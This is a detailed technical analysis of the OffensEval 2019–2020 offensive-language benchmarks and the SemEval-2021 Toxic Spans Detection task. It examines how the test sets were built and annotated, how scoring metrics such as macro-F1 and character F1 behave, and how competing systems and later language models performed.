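The organisers had kept back about three million tweets. They used the four models to pick out probable offensive tweets and checked those by hand. Then they added 2,500 tweets that the models had classified as inoffensive, without checking them. The final test set had 1,080 offensive and 2,807 inoffensive tweets. (*SemEval-2020 Task 12* gives a total of 3,897, but its baseline score is consistent only with 3,887, the total that *XD at SemEval-2020 Task 12* also gives.) The labels for 64% of the test set therefore came from the models alone.

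The published agreement of 0.988 also makes the hand-checking look more thorough than it was. It comes from a trial in which five annotators labelled 48 tweets that the models had already predicted to be offensive. *SemEval-2020 Task 12* calls the figure a kappa, but the formula in *SOLID* is for plain agreement, which can easily be high when nearly every tweet has the same label. After the trial, only one person labelled each tweet.

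*SOLID* gives the selection rules and describes an expanded version of the test with 5,993 tweets. A tweet was "easy offensive" if BERT and the LSTM both labeled it offensive with at least 80% confidence and the other two models agreed. It was "hard offensive" if all four leaned toward that label with less confidence. Similar rules defined easy and hard inoffensive tweets. Tweets that clearly divided the models met none of these rules and were left out of the test, although many of them would probably have been difficult for a new system.

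About four-fifths of the tweets in the expanded test are easy. BERT, trained on OLID alone, scored 0.983 on the easy tweets and 0.557 on the hard ones. A list of 22 curse words scored 0.936 on the easy tweets and 0.580 on the hard ones, where it slightly beat BERT. Most easy offensive tweets contain a swear word. The selection rules favoured such tweets because PMI and FastText, which rely heavily on telltale words, both had to agree. The organisers wanted to collect subtler offence than OLID contained, but these rules filtered much of it out of the test. *SOLID* attributes the high scores partly to the number of easy tweets.

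A system could get a macro-F1 of 0.909 by repeating the four models' verdicts if, as the organisers' description implies, the hand-checked tweets were all ones that the models had judged offensive. There were 1,387 of these tweets, and people overturned the models' verdict on 307. The system would find all 1,080 offensive tweets and wrongly flag those 307, so its F1 would be 0.88 for the offensive class and 0.94 for the inoffensive class.

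The median team in the competition also scored 0.909, 39 of the 81 teams were within 0.3 points of that, and the winner scored about one point higher. Equal scores don't prove that the teams made the same errors as the imaginary system, but the plain BERT model trained by Wiedemann and colleagues had a similar error pattern. It found 98% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged about 10% of the inoffensive ones, against 11% for the imaginary system. Much of the field may have done little more than reproduce the output of four models trained on the 2019 data.

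Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key. For example, the winning system flagged a reply consisting only of "What the fuck" as offensive. The answer key lists it as inoffensive, although the rules count any profanity as offensive.

### The same models on both tests

BERT was used to help choose the 2020 test, so its high score there is partly circular. Models not used in the selection are a better control. In 2023, Zampieri and colleagues ran eight models on both English tests to compare them with the competition winners. Six were general language models, which received a definition of offensive language and the tweet but no labelled examples (zero-shot). The other two, hateBERT and fBERT, were versions of BERT with extra training on abusive or offensive posts. The researchers did not fine-tune these two, but picked the label closest to the tweet in the model's internal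 representation.

| Macro-F1 | 2019 test | 2020 test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition winner | 0.829 | 0.920 | +0.091 |
| BERT trained only on OLID | 0.816 | 0.910 | +0.094 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.793 | 0.910 | +0.117 |
| Llama 2 | 0.715 | 0.874 | +0.159 |
| Falcon | 0.648 | 0.734 | +0.086 |
| MPT | 0.547 | 0.736 | +0.189 |
| hateBERT | 0.507 | 0.552 | +0.045 |
| T0 | 0.430 | 0.397 | −0.033 |
| fBERT | 0.329 | 0.338 | +0.009 |
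| RedPajama | 0.267 | 0.375 | +0.108 |
| Calls everything inoffensive | 0.419 | 0.419 | 0 |

(The BERT row combines the 2019 figure from *SOLID* with the 2020 figure from Wiedemann and colleagues, who trained their models separately.)

Flan-T5, a Google model trained to follow instructions on more than a thousand tasks, and Llama 2 both gained more from the 2019 test to the 2020 test than the winners did, though neither model had changed. The weakest models are less informative, since three of them did worse on the 2020 test than a system that labels every tweet inoffensive. The share of offensive tweets can't explain the gains either, because it was about 28% in both years.

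The swearing plausibly explains part of the rise. In *Please note that I'm just an AI*, Dönmez, Vu and Falenska (2024) tested sixteen language models on a different collection of posts and found that they relied too heavily on profanity to judge what was offensive. Such models should do well on a test where most of the offensive tweets contain swear words.

The comparison is good evidence that the 2020 test was easier, by enough to explain the entire rise in the winning score. It doesn't show how much of the difference came from the swear words, the unchecked labels, or the change in subject matter from OLID, which focused heavily on politics. Leaked test data could also have inflated some of the zero-shot scores, but it would have had to raise scores more on the 2020 test to produce this pattern.

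The comparison doesn't rule out real progress either. RoBERTa and the ensembles beat plain BERT by about a point on the 2020 test, and their lead might be larger on harder tweets. Running the 2020 winner on the 2019 test would be one way to check. Wiedemann and colleagues did this to choose which system to submit, but all the scores in their paper are from the 2020 test.

### Where SOLID's labels did help

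The organisers' explanation fits the finer levels of the scheme better. At level C (the type of target), the winning score rose from 0.660 to 0.715, which they cited as further evidence for SOLID. They didn't mention level B (targeted or untargeted), where the winning score fell from 0.755 to 0.746. Neither change means much by itself because the 2019 and 2020 tests were so different. At level B, 27 of the 240 test tweets were untargeted in 2019, compared with 1,072 of 1,922 in 2020.

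The comparisons in *SOLID* are more useful because they keep the test fixed. On the 2019 test, adding the automatic labels raised BERT's score from 0.687 to 0.729 at level B and from 0.589 to 0.643 at level C. On the new test, its score rose 11 points at level B and 2 points at level C. OLID's smallest classes at these levels have so few training tweets that even noisy extra examples helped. But the same labels lowered FastText's score by more than seven points at level C on the 2019 test.

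The official ranking is consistent with this. The team that won level A without SOLID's labels scored 0.660 at level B and 0.668 at level C. Galileo, a team that trained smaller "student" models to imitate larger "teacher" ones, won those two levels with 0.746 and 0.715.

### The Arabic, Danish, Greek and Turkish tracks

For the yes/no contests in the other four languages, people labelled all of the data.

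| Language | How the organisers found the posts | Agreement (kappa) | Offensive share of test | Best macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Tweets with at least two particles of address | 0.92 | 20% | 0.902 |
| Danish | Facebook, Reddit and newspaper comments, some found through abusive terms | not given | 12% | 0.812 |
| Greek | Tweets about television or politics, or containing pejorative terms or "you are" | 0.78 | 28% | 0.852 |
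| Turkish | Nearly random tweets | 0.76 | 20% | 0.826 |

The organisers collected tweets in different ways, so the scores don't establish that offensive language is easiest to detect in Arabic and hardest in Danish. The Arabic organisers searched for "ya", a particle that introduces the person or group being addressed, like "O" in "O coward", so their data probably contain many direct insults. The Turkish organisers did nothing to find offensive tweets, yet 19% of their tweets were offensive, whereas *SOLID* puts the share among random tweets at less than 3%. The gap is so wide that the annotators may have had different ideas of what counts as offensive.

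The annotators also differed by language. One native speaker labelled the Arabic tweets, and men aged 25 to 40 labelled the Danish comments. Three volunteers judged each Greek tweet, but usually only one judged each Turkish tweet.

The share of offensive posts also affects the score directly. Suppose a system finds 80% of the offensive posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Its macro-F1 would be 0.84 with the Greek test's share of offensive posts but 0.79 with the Danish share, because the Danish test has fewer offensive posts to find and more harmless ones to flag by mistake. That difference of about five points is larger than the one between the winning Greek and Danish scores.

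An experiment on the Danish data shows how much the share of offensive comments in a test set can affect the score. In *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs*, Adl Zarabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models and tested them on different mixtures of offensive and non-offensive comments, keeping the language and source the same. The best F1 for the offensive class was 0.84 when half of the test comments were offensive. When about 13% were offensive, which is the natural share, the best F1 was 0.62 for models trained on data with that share and 0.70 for models trained on balanced data.

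The official Danish test had only 41 offensive comments, so finding one more would have raised a system's score by nearly a point. This makes the scores unreliable for comparing Danish with other languages, or even Danish systems with each other.

Galileo was the only team in the top three in every language. It used XLM-RoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained on about 100 languages, and fine-tuned it on the data for all five languages at once. It won the Turkish track with no special treatment of Turkish, ahead of two teams from Turkey that had used Turkish resources. In Arabic and Danish, however, the winners used BERT models made for those languages. A system without a neural network came sixth in Danish.

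### Results since the competitions

Researchers still use the OffensEval data, but the recent results come mostly from small or outdated language models, so they are weak evidence of what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

Models of BERT's type still score around 0.8 on the 2019 English test. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, a multilingual BERT trained on OLID reached 0.795. The researchers chose it because they needed a model that also handled French and Arabic, and they weren't trying to set a record.

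Larger models have not changed the score much on the 2020 English data. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of Discourse*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5, Mistral and a small Flan-T5 on 5,000 English tweets, half of them offensive. The three models scored between 0.905 and 0.909, and Mistral reached 0.912 after also training on Spanish and German posts. The 2020 winner scored higher, at 0.920. GPT-3.5 correctly classified 99.8% of the offensive tweets and 88.9% of the inoffensive ones. A system that repeated the predictions of SOLID's four models would correctly classify 100% and 89.1%.

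The same study included the German tweets of GermEval 2018, all labelled by people. GPT-3.5 scored 0.845 on them, nearly eight points above the winner of that competition, and 0.852 with additional training data and instructions in German. A more capable model could show its advantage on the German test but not on the English one, probably because the 2020 English test leaves little room for improvement except on disputed or mislabelled tweets.

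Zero-shot results in the other languages have been much lower. In the 2023 comparison by Zampieri and colleagues, Flan-T5 scored 0.530 in Arabic, 0.532 in Greek and 0.451 in Turkish, where labeling everything inoffensive scores 0.444. The researchers attribute the low scores to a lack of training data in those languages.

Newer models did better in Greek but still fell short of the 2020 winner's 0.852. Pavlopoulos, Pouli and colleagues (2025), in *Open or Closed LLM for Lesser-Resourced Languages*, reported 0.65 for GPT-4o mini and 0.60 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Only 27 of the 175 tweets in their sample were offensive, a much smaller share than in the full test. They also treated the task as detecting toxicity, while the labels count harmless swearing as offensive.

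The Danish experiments had a similar mismatch. Adl Zarabi and colleagues fine-tuned their models with a question that asked, in Danish, whether a text was hate speech, which is a narrower category than the labels cover. Their best F1 for the offensive class on the natural mixture was 0.70, which corresponds to a macro-F1 of roughly 0.8. The 2020 winner scored a similar 0.812, but on different test comments, because Adl Zarabi and colleagues divided the data differently.

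Some of the low scores also reflect a failure to answer in the required format more than a failure to recognise offence. The researchers counted any reply without a verdict in the expected form as "not offensive", and such replies made up 21.5% of the "not offensive" total.

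## How were toxic spans annotated and scored?

OffensEval's labels describe a whole post, so a moderator who doubts a label has to guess which words led to it. In January 2021, SemEval ran a competition called Toxic Spans Detection, using posts that crowd workers had already judged toxic. Systems had to mark the stretches of text that made each post toxic, known as toxic spans.

SemEval's *Task description* says that moderators of news sites often deal with long comments and want more than an unexplained toxicity score. *SemEval-2021 Task 5*, the report on the competition by Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021), adds that highlighted words would help moderators approve or reject a detector's decision faster. But the posts used in the task average only about 200 characters, less than a full-length tweet.

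Each system outputs a list of character positions, counted from zero. *MIPT-NSU-UTMN at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), a paper by one of the teams, reproduces the organisers' example: "This is a stupid example, so thank you for nothing a!@#!@". The correct answer is positions 10 to 15 ("stupid") and 51 to 56 (the disguised swear word). An empty list is a valid answer. Teams could train a system on posts with marked spans, or take a detector trained on whole-post labels and extract the words that most influenced its classification.

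The test period lasted three weeks, compared with two days for the first level of OffensEval 2019. Each team could submit ten answers a day in the first week, five in the second and one in the third. The organisers lowered the limit to make it harder to tune a system to the test posts, but a team could still submit more than a hundred times. Valid answers came from 91 teams.

### Civil Comments

The posts come from Civil Comments, a start-up whose software ran the comment sections of about 50 English-language news sites. It launched in 2015, when many publications were closing their comment sections because moderation took too much work. Civil Comments relied on commenters to review each other's posts. The company shut down in 2017, and its founders worked with Jigsaw to release about two million comments.

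Jigsaw then had crowd workers label the comments for another Kaggle contest. A comment's toxicity score is the share of its raters who called it toxic. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), which uses 448,000 of the comments, reports that each comment usually had up to ten raters. The raters could not see the comment a post was replying to, according to the documentation for TensorFlow, which distributes a copy of the dataset.

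Pavlopoulos and colleagues selected about 11,000 comments for span annotation from about 30,000 that a majority of at least three raters had called toxic. They then removed duplicates and the comments used to test raters, which left 10,629. They put 7,939 in the training set, 690 in a trial set released early, and 2,000 in the test set.

Few of these posts were borderline. *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Paraschiv, Cercel and Dascalu, 2021) found only 17 test posts with an original toxicity score below 0.75. This means that for nearly every test post, at least three in four of the original raters had called the post toxic.

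### How the raters marked the posts

The organisers hired new raters through Appen, a crowd-work company. A rater read one comment at a time and highlighted each toxic stretch of text, deciding how long it should be. For each stretch, the rater also chose a type: insult, threat, identity-based attack, profanity or obscenity, or other toxicity. A rater who thought the comment was not toxic, or was toxic as a whole, ticked a box and highlighted nothing.

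The organisers say they asked raters to choose a type mainly to get them thinking about the task, and they merged all the types afterwards. *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions* (Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by the organisers, gives more detail on the annotation. They accepted only raters who got at least 70% of the quiz questions right, and the most common home countries were Venezuela and the United States. The annotation cost $21,089, about three times as much as labelling whole posts would have.

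The two papers give different numbers of raters per post. In 2021 the organisers wrote that they had assigned seven, although some posts ended up with fewer, as few as three in the test set and two in the other sets. In 2022 they wrote that they had used three. They also reported paying for 59,486 judgements on 11,035 posts, or about 5.4 per post, which fits the 2021 account better, even if some of those judgements were answers to quiz questions.

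The organisers counted a character as toxic in the gold answer if more than half of the raters included it in a span. In an example with invented votes, five people rate the real test post "Youre an idiot." Three highlight "idiot", one highlights "an idiot" and one highlights nothing. The gold span is "idiot", because each of its letters gets four votes out of five, while "an" gets only one.

This rule can mark only part of a word. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *HITSZ-HLT at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, found partly marked words in the training data and corrected the markings before training the system that won the competition.

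### How far the raters agreed

To measure agreement, the organisers treated each character as a separate item that a rater had labelled toxic or not. They calculated kappa for each pair of raters on a post, then averaged over pairs and posts. The average was 0.61 on an initial sample of 35 posts and always above 0.55 on later samples of up to 1,000 posts. They considered this reasonably high for such a subjective task.

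Kappa is a strict measure here because toxic characters are rare. Suppose one rater marks "idiot" and another marks "an idiot" in a comment of 200 characters. They agree on 197 characters, or 98.5%. But two raters who marked five and eight characters at random would agree on 93.7%, so kappa is only (0.985 − 0.937) / (1 − 0.937) = 0.76.

For their 2022 paper, Pavlopoulos and colleagues asked five raters to mark the toxic spans in 87 random posts from the dataset, and the average kappa was 0.48. The original raters had judged all of these posts toxic, but a majority of the new raters found only 51 of them toxic, and only 31 were judged toxic by all five. Kappa rose to 0.55 on the 51 posts and to 0.65 on the 31. The raters therefore disagreed over spans partly because they disagreed over whether the posts were toxic at all.

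### What the gold spans look like

| | Trial | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 690 | 7,939 | 2,000 |
| Average post length, characters | 199 | 205 | 186 |
| Average span length, characters | 10.8 | 13.1 | 7.9 |
| Average number of spans per post | 1.43 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Posts with no span | 6.2% | 6.1% | 19.7% |

Most spans in the training set are single words. The most frequent, such as "stupid" and "idiot", occur hundreds of times and are also common in the other two sets. Phrases such as "white trash" and "mentally ill" are rarer and vary from set to set. A few spans are very long. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) reports a 176-word span in the trial and training data, where the average is 2.29 words.

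About 70% of the test posts have exactly one span, 10% have more than one, and the rest have none. *UIT-ISE-NLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Luu and Nguyen, 2021) reports these figures as counts of toxic words, but the counts average 0.925 per post, almost exactly the organisers' average number of spans, so they are probably counts of spans.

Several teams found mistakes in the gold answers. Raters had sometimes marked a word in one place but not where it occurred again in the same post. In other posts they had missed toxic words or marked harmless ones. *You Only Prompt Once* (2023) examined 100 test posts where its system's answer differed from the gold answer, and attributed some of the differences to mistakes in the gold answer. In one post, the system marked both "stupid" and "idiots", but the gold answer left out "idiots". A system can therefore lose points for marking toxic words that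 the raters missed. The organisers suggested using more raters per post in future.

### Toxic posts with no toxic span

The gold answer is empty for 394 of the 2,000 test posts, although the original raters had judged them all toxic.

Sometimes the toxicity is only implied. One comment in the dataset complains of being "tired of all these Portlanders moving to California and ruining the culture". The message is hostile, but no single word is. In other cases the raters may have thought the whole comment was at fault, and the instructions told them to tick a box instead of highlighting all of it. (The gold answer does cover the entire text of 34 posts in the 2022 version of the dataset. Most are very short, and 14 consist of a single word.)

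The raters can also fail to agree on any one word. The test post "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove." has an empty gold answer, even though it contains an obvious insult. One rater may have marked "despicable", another "trash", and a third may have decided that the comment isn't toxic. No character would then have more than one vote, even though two of the three raters found something toxic.

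The published data include each rater's marks and ticked boxes, so researchers can look up why a rater highlighted nothing. The gold answer is an empty list whatever the reason.

Annotator disagreement probably explains why many posts have no gold span. In the 2022 paper, Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that about 5,000 of some 11,000 posts have none. The competition data came from the same collection, but only about 920 of its 10,629 posts have no gold span. Thousands of posts must therefore have a gold span in one version but not the other. Neither paper explains the difference, but since the posts are largely the same, it must come mostly from how the organisers collected or combined the votes.

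Within the competition data, empty answers are three times as common in the test set as in the training set. Paraschiv and colleagues found that posts in the two sets were about equally toxic, with average scores of 0.844 in the test set and 0.843 in the training set. But the test spans are much shorter, averaging 7.9 characters against 13.1. Here too, a stricter vote may explain both differences, because it would trim the edges of long spans and remove spans with little support. The organisers wrote that the reason for so many empty answers was not readily evident, but that their way of combining the votes could have contributed.

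### Character F1

The organisers scored each post by character F1, which is F1 calculated on the characters of one post instead of on whole posts. The formula can be written as:

F1 = 2 × characters in both answers / (characters marked by the system + characters in the gold answer)

In "Youre an idiot." the gold span is "idiot", at positions 9 to 13. A system that marks only those five characters gets an F1 of 1. Marking "an idiot" covers eight characters, counting the space, so recall is 1, precision is 5/8, and F1 is 2 × 5 / (8 + 5), or 0.77. Marking the whole sentence gives an F1 of 10/20, or 0.50, which rises to 10/19, or 0.53, if the full stop is left out.

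Marking everything scores as high as 0.5 here because the comment is unusually short. If "idiot" were the only gold span in a comment of 186 characters, the average length in the test set, marking the entire comment would score only 0.05.

Long words count for more than short ones. One test post contains the phrases "make stupid decisions" and "no cure for stupidity", and its gold answer is "stupid" and "stupidity". A system that finds only "stupid" scores 0.57, and one that finds only "stupidity" scores 0.75, although each has found one of the two insults.

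A system's final score is the average of its F1 scores over all posts, so a three-word comment counts as much as one of a thousand characters. Zhu and colleagues point out that applying the usual F1 formula to a system's average precision and recall therefore doesn't give its final score. Their winning system had an average precision of 0.75 and an average recall of 0.90, which would give an F1 of 0.82, but its official score was 0.71. A post with perfect recall and poor precision raises the average recall but still has a low F1.

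Character F1 is always close to kappa when toxic characters are rare. For the two raters who marked "idiot" and "an idiot" in a 200-character comment, kappa is 0.76 and character F1 is 0.77. The organisers' kappa of 0.55 to 0.61 therefore suggests that one rater's marks, scored against another's, would reach a character F1 of roughly 0.6. Systems could still score higher, because the gold answer combines several raters and is more stable than any one rater's marks.

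### The rule for posts without a span

If a post's gold answer is empty, calculating recall would require dividing by zero. The organisers therefore added a rule that a system scores 1 on such a post if it marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything. The gold answer for "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove." is empty, so a system that highlights only "trash" scores 0, the same as one that highlights the whole sentence.

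A system that never marks anything would score 0.197 on the test set, because 19.7% of the posts have no gold span. It would score 0.061 on the training set. The organisers' random baseline, which marked each character with a probability of one half, scored 0.122 on the test set, less than the system that marks nothing. A system that marks something in every post can score at most 0.803 on the test set.

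Real systems lost many points on the empty posts. The model submitted by Paraschiv and colleagues scored 0.657 and marked a span in 295 of the 394 empty posts. Those errors lowered its score by 14.75 points out of 100, more than two-fifths of all the points it lost. It was correct on about 25% of the empty posts, while its average score on posts with a gold span works out at 0.76. The official score combines two quite different abilities, finding toxic words and recognising when the raters had agreed on none.

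Leaving a post blank is also the better choice only when there is a high chance that the gold answer is empty. If p is the probability of an empty gold answer, a blank scores p on average. Marking a span scores (1 − p) × f on average, where f is the expected F1 on a post that does have a gold span. With f at 0.76, a blank is better only if p is above 0.43. A model trained on data in which 6% of posts have no gold span will seldom estimate p to be that high.

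Researchers on other tasks have scored empty answers less harshly. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025), which concerns mistakes in machine translation, uses a measure called SoftF1. When only one of the two answers is empty, SoftF1 is between 0 and 1 and falls with every wrongly marked error, so marking one word lowers the score less than marking ten. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports a separate score for texts in which at least one side marked nothing. This score is 1 if neither side marked anything. If only one side did, the score falls as the number of spans it marked grows.

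A simpler option is to keep F1 but report it separately for items that should be empty and items that should not, as *An LLM-enabled semantic-centric framework to consume privacy policies* (2025) does. In the toxic spans competition, this would have shown the gap between 0.25 and 0.76 without changing how individual posts were scored.

### Other ways to score a span

The organisers took the idea of scoring characters from *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019), which scored fragments ranging from single words to more than a sentence. That paper did not use exact match, the standard measure for finding names in text, because it gives no credit for a span whose boundaries are slightly off. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), a competition on propaganda, also gave credit for partial matches.

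Partial credit is still useful for toxic spans, though less so because most are single words with clear boundaries. Exact match would give 0 to a system that marked "an idiot" instead of "idiot", a difference that would hardly matter to a moderator.

Token F1 works like character F1 but counts words or parts of words, so "stupid" and "stupidity" would have equal weight if each counted as one token. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) uses it to score systems that find false statements in language model output. The paper compares it with intersection-over-union (IoU), which divides the amount of text included in both answers by the amount included in at least one. Since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), the paper expects the two measures to rank systems similarly.

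F1 and IoU always rank answers to a single post in the same order, but their averages over many posts can rank systems differently. Suppose one system has an IoU of 0.5 on each of two posts, while another has 1 on one post and 0 on the other. Both have an average IoU of 0.5, but the first has an average F1 of 0.67 and the second only 0.50. Compared with IoU, F1 favours systems that are often roughly right over those that are either perfect or completely wrong.

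Some researchers use a threshold to count a whole span as either found or missed. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how to detect false statements by language models, includes a measure that normally requires the predicted span to cover at least 80% of the gold span, and at least 40% of the predicted span to lie inside the gold span. *STaR-DRO* (2026) is more lenient, counting a match if either span contains the other or if their token-level intersection over union (IoU) is at least 0.6.

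The table applies these measures to "Youre an idiot.", with "idiot" as the gold span.

| System marks | Character F1 | Token F1 | IoU, characters | Exact match | 80% and 40% coverage | Containment or IoU of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "an idiot" | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Youre an idiot" | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Youre" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

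A system that marks the whole sentence can score anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the measure. The containment rule would be a poor choice for toxic spans, because a system could highlight all of every comment and get full credit whenever a gold span existed. The coverage rule avoids this, but a small change in a span's length can drop the score from 1 to 0. Character F1 falls gradually as the system marks more harmless text.

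*Mycelium* also proposes a measure called Span Coverage F1, which counts a predicted span as correct only if it lies entirely inside a gold span. A prediction of "an idiot" would score 0 against a gold span of "idiot", but "crap" would score 1 against "piece of crap". Character F1 gives "crap" only 0.47 because it covers 4 of the 13 characters. Many systems in this competition lost points under character F1 for leaving out small words such as "of". Span Coverage F1 would suit a tool that only needs to show a moderator where to look, but it wouldn't measure whether the tool had found the whole insult.

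### Only toxic posts, and only one kind of span

Pavlopoulos and colleagues acknowledged that the competition included only posts people had already judged toxic. They proposed that future systems should first decide whether a post is toxic and mark spans only if it is. In their 2022 paper, they defended the simpler design as a first step. A site could add a span finder to its existing toxicity detector and run it only on posts the detector flags.

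The competition could not show, however, what a span finder does with harmless posts, some of which any toxicity detector will wrongly flag. Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* by adding an equal number of non-toxic Civil Comments posts to the data. Their BERT span finder, trained only on the competition's toxic posts, marked something in 49% of the harmless ones. Putting a toxicity classifier in front of it cut that share to about 5% and hardly changed the score on the toxic posts (0.644 without the classifier, 0.639 with it). The two-step design that the organisers recommended therefore works well on this data, but a span finder trained only on toxic posts should not be used on its own.

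Adding harmless posts also makes the official average less useful, because a system that marks nothing gets a full point for each one. With forty harmless posts for each toxic one, a ratio the organisers considered closer to real life, such a system would score 0.98. Schouten and colleagues avoided this by scoring toxic and non-toxic posts separately and combining the two scores the way F1 combines precision and recall. The same system would get 0.33 under their method.

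The other limit the organisers acknowledged is that they merged the types of toxicity, so a system gets the same credit for finding a threat as for an insult of the same length. The raters had marked insults in more than 6,000 of the 7,939 training posts, and insults were just as dominant in the test set, so a system could miss most of the threats with little effect on its score. The organisers suggested that future competitions ask for the type along with the span, partly because "threat" or "profanity" can be easier to define than "toxic". They had already collected the necessary labels and included them in the data they released in 2022.

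## How much better than a word list were the span systems?

Most toxic spans in the 2021 competition were single, familiar insults, so a list of such words is a natural baseline for the systems. The winning system reached a character F1 of 0.708. A list of 119 words, which the winning team built for comparison, reached 0.650 and would have beaten at least 35 of the 91 teams.

Only 36 teams published a description of their system. According to Pavlopoulos and colleagues, the great majority of these fine-tuned a language model to tag words. A few teams also tried to extract the words that led a classifier to its label for a whole post, or tested word lists.

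### Sequence labelling

In sequence labelling, a model gives every word a tag. The usual tags are B for the first word of a toxic span, I for any later word in the same span, and O for a word outside all spans. In the post "See a shrink you pathetic troll", the gold span is "pathetic troll", so the correct tags are O, O, O, O, B, I.

The winners, Zhu and colleagues, built two taggers that work in this way:

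1. BERT turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it.
2. A small extra layer uses those numbers to score the three possible tags for each word.
3. A conditional random field (CRF) adds a score for each pair of neighbouring tags, which it has learned from the training posts, and picks the sequence with the highest total.
4. The program converts the tagged words back into character positions.

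Suppose "pathetic" scores 2.0 for O and 1.8 for B, and "troll" scores 2.5 for I and 1.0 for B. Choosing the best tag for each word separately gives O then I, which is impossible because an I has to follow a B or another I. If the CRF adds 1 when I follows B and subtracts 4 when I follows O, then B then I scores 5.3 in total, and O then I scores only 0.5.

The CRF made little difference in this task. Ghosh and Kumar's seventh-placed system (*Cisco at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, 2021) lost 0.7 points when they removed it, and Schouten and colleagues did slightly better without one. That makes sense if most spans are one word long and have no neighbouring tags to agree with.

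Step 4 takes some care because BERT splits rare words into pieces and ignores spaces. Khan, Ma and Vosoughi (2021), in *Lone Pine at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, marked a whole word as toxic if any piece of it was, and also marked the characters between consecutive toxic pieces.

For each word, the winners' third model estimates the probability that a span starts there and the probability that one ends there, then joins every likely start to the nearest likely end on its right. (The organisers' report describes a more elaborate search for the best combination of starts and ends, but Zhu and colleagues write that they chose the simpler method.) Models of this kind can join a start to the wrong end. In *NLRG at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, Chhablani, Sharma and colleagues (2021) give the example of "Stupid is as stupid does", where their start-and-end model marked "Stupid is as stupid" as one span, while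 their tagger correctly marked the two occurrences of "stupid".

The winning system kept a character if at least two of its three models had marked it. Each model alone scored between 0.693 and 0.694, so the vote added about 1.4 points.

The runner-up was 0.06 points behind, about as much as one post can add to the score. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *S-NLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, started from a RoBERTa model already trained to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. That training raised the score by 0.7 points over ordinary RoBERTa. They built two taggers on this model. One combined RoBERTa's output with other numerical representations of words and scored 0.703. The other also learned from 30,000 extra posts that an earlier version of the tagger had labelled, and scored 0.695.

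Keeping only the characters that both taggers had marked raised the score to 0.708, while keeping those that either had marked lowered it to 0.691. Chhablani and colleagues saw the same pattern when they combined three versions of a RoBERTa tagger (0.690 against 0.677). The individual models evidently marked too much, and combining them helped partly by removing the excess.

### Rationale extraction

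Rationale extraction finds toxic words with the help of whole-post labels, which nearly two million Civil Comments posts already had:

1. Train a classifier to tell toxic posts from harmless ones.
2. Give it a toxic post and calculate how much each word contributed to the verdict.
3. Mark the words whose contribution is above a threshold.

Teams calculated the contributions in several ways:

- **Attention.** Some networks give each word a weight when they combine the words of a post, and the method uses these weights as the contributions.
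- **Word deletion.** The program removes one word at a time and measures how far the toxicity score falls.
- **LIME.** The program deletes many random sets of words, then fits a simple formula that predicts the classifier's score from the words that remain. The weight of a word in the formula is its contribution.
- **SHAP.** The program estimates the average effect of adding a word to different combinations of the other words.

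The choice between word deletion and SHAP matters when a post contains two insults. Suppose a classifier gives a post a toxicity of 0.95 with both insults, 0.90 with either one, and 0.10 with neither. Deleting one insult lowers the score by only 0.05, so word deletion may miss both. SHAP averages that 0.05 with the 0.80 that the insult adds when the other is absent, and assigns each insult 0.425.

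Pluciński and Klimczak (2021), in *GHOST at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, compared two of these methods. Attention in an LSTM network trained on 350,000 comments scored 0.497, and SHAP applied to a BERT classifier scored 0.599. The attention method missed far more toxic words. Pluciński and Klimczak suggest this was because the network put much of its attention on one very toxic word, which was enough to classify the post, and little on the rest.

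The organisers' report lists the SHAP result as the best of its kind and says that the methods that work with any classifier beat attention. But attention is not always the weaker choice, since *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* reports 0.609 for attention on top of BERT after removing common words such as "the".

Benlahbib, Alami and Alami (2021), in *LISAC FSDM USMBA at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, applied LIME to a linear support vector machine, a much simpler classifier than BERT, and still reached 0.592. A linear text classifier normally gives each word a fixed weight, regardless of the words around it. If theirs did, their method was close to a word list with weights learned from whole-post labels.

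In practice, rationale extraction needs some posts with marked spans to choose the threshold, although Pavlopoulos and colleagues call it promising because it needs none. Pluciński and Klimczak chose their threshold by comparing span scores on validation posts. A few hundred marked posts should be enough for this, while a tagger learns from thousands.

### Word lists

Zhu and colleagues built their list from the training spans. They gave each word a toxicity score:

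toxicity score = times the word occurs inside a toxic span / times it occurs in all the training posts

If "idiot" occurred 500 times, 450 of them inside a span, its score would be 0.9. If "white" occurred 300 times, 30 of them inside a span such as "white trash", its score would be 0.1. The list contains the words that score above 0.5, and the system marks them wherever they appear. Zhu and colleagues seem to have compared thresholds on the test posts, which would inflate the result, but probably only slightly, because 0.5 is an obvious choice.

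They also tried extending the list with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words, and with words that occur in similar contexts. Both extensions found more toxic words but also added harmless ones, and the score fell by almost a point.

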